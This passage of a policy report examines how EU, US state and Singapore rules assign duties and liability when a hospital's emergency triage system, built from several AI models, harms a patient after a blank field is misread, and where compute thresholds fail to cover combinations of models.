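Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as an interface. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital's system is high-risk no matter how small its models are.

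| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, keep technical records, design it for human oversight, monitor it after sale |
| Suppliers of the speech recogniser and scoring model | Suppliers of components | Agree in writing what information, access and help the assembler will get |
| Supplier of the language model | Supplier of a component and provider of a general-purpose model | The same agreement, plus up-to-date documentation for companies that build on the model |
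| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs, report serious incidents |

Under Article 25, the hospital would become the provider if it put its own name on the system, substantially modified it, or took a product sold for another purpose and used it for triage. A hospital that connected three general products itself could therefore take on all the assembler's duties, perhaps without realising it.

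Making the assembler responsible is sensible because it chose which models to combine and can test them together. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to internal errors and inconsistencies, a requirement that fits the blank field well.

The main weakness in the rules is that an assembler may not know enough about the components it uses. Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers but doesn't specifically require them to give notice before an update, and a small assembler may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. Suppliers of free, open-source components don't need an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. An assembler can protect itself by staying on one version of each model until it has tested the next, provided the supplier keeps the old version available.

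The provider must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the rules. A new way of marking an empty field could meet that definition but would probably look too minor for anyone to check.

#### What the nurse can see

Article 14 requires the assembler to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The nurse must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

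The nurse could have overridden the low score but had no reason to. If the screen had shown the completed form next to the score, with the unasked questions marked, the nurse could have asked about breathlessness. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require overseers to see what passes between components, though they may need to in a composed system.

### Which rules apply now?

If the patient came to harm in December 2026, the high-risk duties would not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that stand-alone systems in listed fields now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Those fields include access to essential services, which covers emergency triage. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, which could also matter if the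 triage software counts as a medical device.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The Act exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear how many small updates to components would add up to a significant change.

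Until then, the hospital and the assembler still have to follow medical device law, where it applies, and ordinary national law on negligence.

#### Compensation for the patient

The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation, which the patient would have to seek under national law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will change that law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly covers software, and the patient could use it to claim from the assembler without proving that anyone was careless. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in that component made the whole product defective.

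If several companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology is too complex for the patient to prove this and the claim is likely to be right. These rules handle shared responsibility fairly well for patients, because they don't have to work out each company's share of the blame.

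#### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment did not delay these powers, according to ComplexDiscovery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

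In the hospital's system, these powers cover only the language model. A national authority will supervise the whole system, and can ask the AI Office for help if it can't get the information it needs about the model. An investigation of a blank field could therefore involve two regulators and four companies.

### What thresholds leave out

Some rules apply only to the most powerful models. Lawmakers mostly identify these by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and two American states also use the developer's revenue.

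| Law | Threshold for a model | Threshold for its developer | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or selection by the Commission | None | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Applied since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year for the strictest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
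| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below all three thresholds. Ten different models trained at this scale would together use about six times the EU threshold, but all three laws apply their thresholds to each model separately. Connecting finished models requires no further training, so it doesn't raise any model's total.

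These rules do not cover narrow models of any size, because their definitions include only models with general abilities. A system made entirely of separately trained specialists would therefore never reach a threshold. If a system uses many copies of one very large model, the rules cover that model, but the threshold does not depend on how many copies are running.

The gap in the rules for combinations of small models may matter less than it seems for now. In experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, no combination of copies of a small model matched a single answer from a larger one. A small orchestrator that directs large models can do much more, but some of the models it calls may be above a threshold.

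In any case, these laws would not help the patient. SB 53 is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

#### Frontier models below the threshold

Single models can also fall below the American thresholds, even when they are among the best available. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

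California's threshold also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning. That doesn't close the gap, because Anthropic's figure already includes that training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models.

If Anthropic has trained even one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 still applies to the company, which must publish a safety framework. But the law requires a report only with each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for models below that threshold. A developer that kept every model below the threshold would be outside the law, however high its revenue.

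The EU is better placed because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can select a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But the Commission can select only models. A group of agents that was very good at breaking into computers, for example, might be neither on the Act's list of high-risk systems nor built on any model the Commission had selected.

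Computation is a practical threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts and because it spares small companies from rules meant for large ones. Replacing it with another measure of single models would still leave out combinations of models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes the exchange of data but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model can do when connected to others.

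### Guidance for systems of agents

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that Singapore revised it in May. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), its four parts are assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly.

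Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and the guidance also covers organisations that use other companies' agents (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Having bought the system from another company would not excuse a hospital from responsibility.

The triage system is a fixed pipeline rather than a group of agents, but the same approach would suit it. The hospital and the assembler could name one person who must approve every update to a model and who could refuse until someone had tested the whole chain. This would probably have prevented the harm in the example, but it would also make updates slower.

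### Proposals in the United States

The US Congress has passed none of the following proposals. The SAFE AI Act has gone furthest on liability for frontier models, but it is only a discussion draft. Its sponsors released it on 2 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

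A patient is a third party, but this rule would fit the triage case badly. The language model left a field blank, and the scoring model treated the blank as "no". Each company could say that its own model had done what the company intended, since the unintended result came from combining the two. The draft is also about frontier models, and the system might not contain any.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, fits the hospital's case better because it would apply product liability to AI systems, including those that work with other software. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, "developer" would include anyone who designs or substantially modifies a system, which would cover the assembler.

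The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has written model bills for states to adopt. One (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would allow joint and several liability along a frontier model's supply chain, so that an injured person could recover full damages from any liable company. Another would rule out the defence that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. But the second bill's definition of a "high-capability" model excludes any model designed and used only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. This would exclude the scoring model, and a system could contain any number of such models without any of them meeting the definition.
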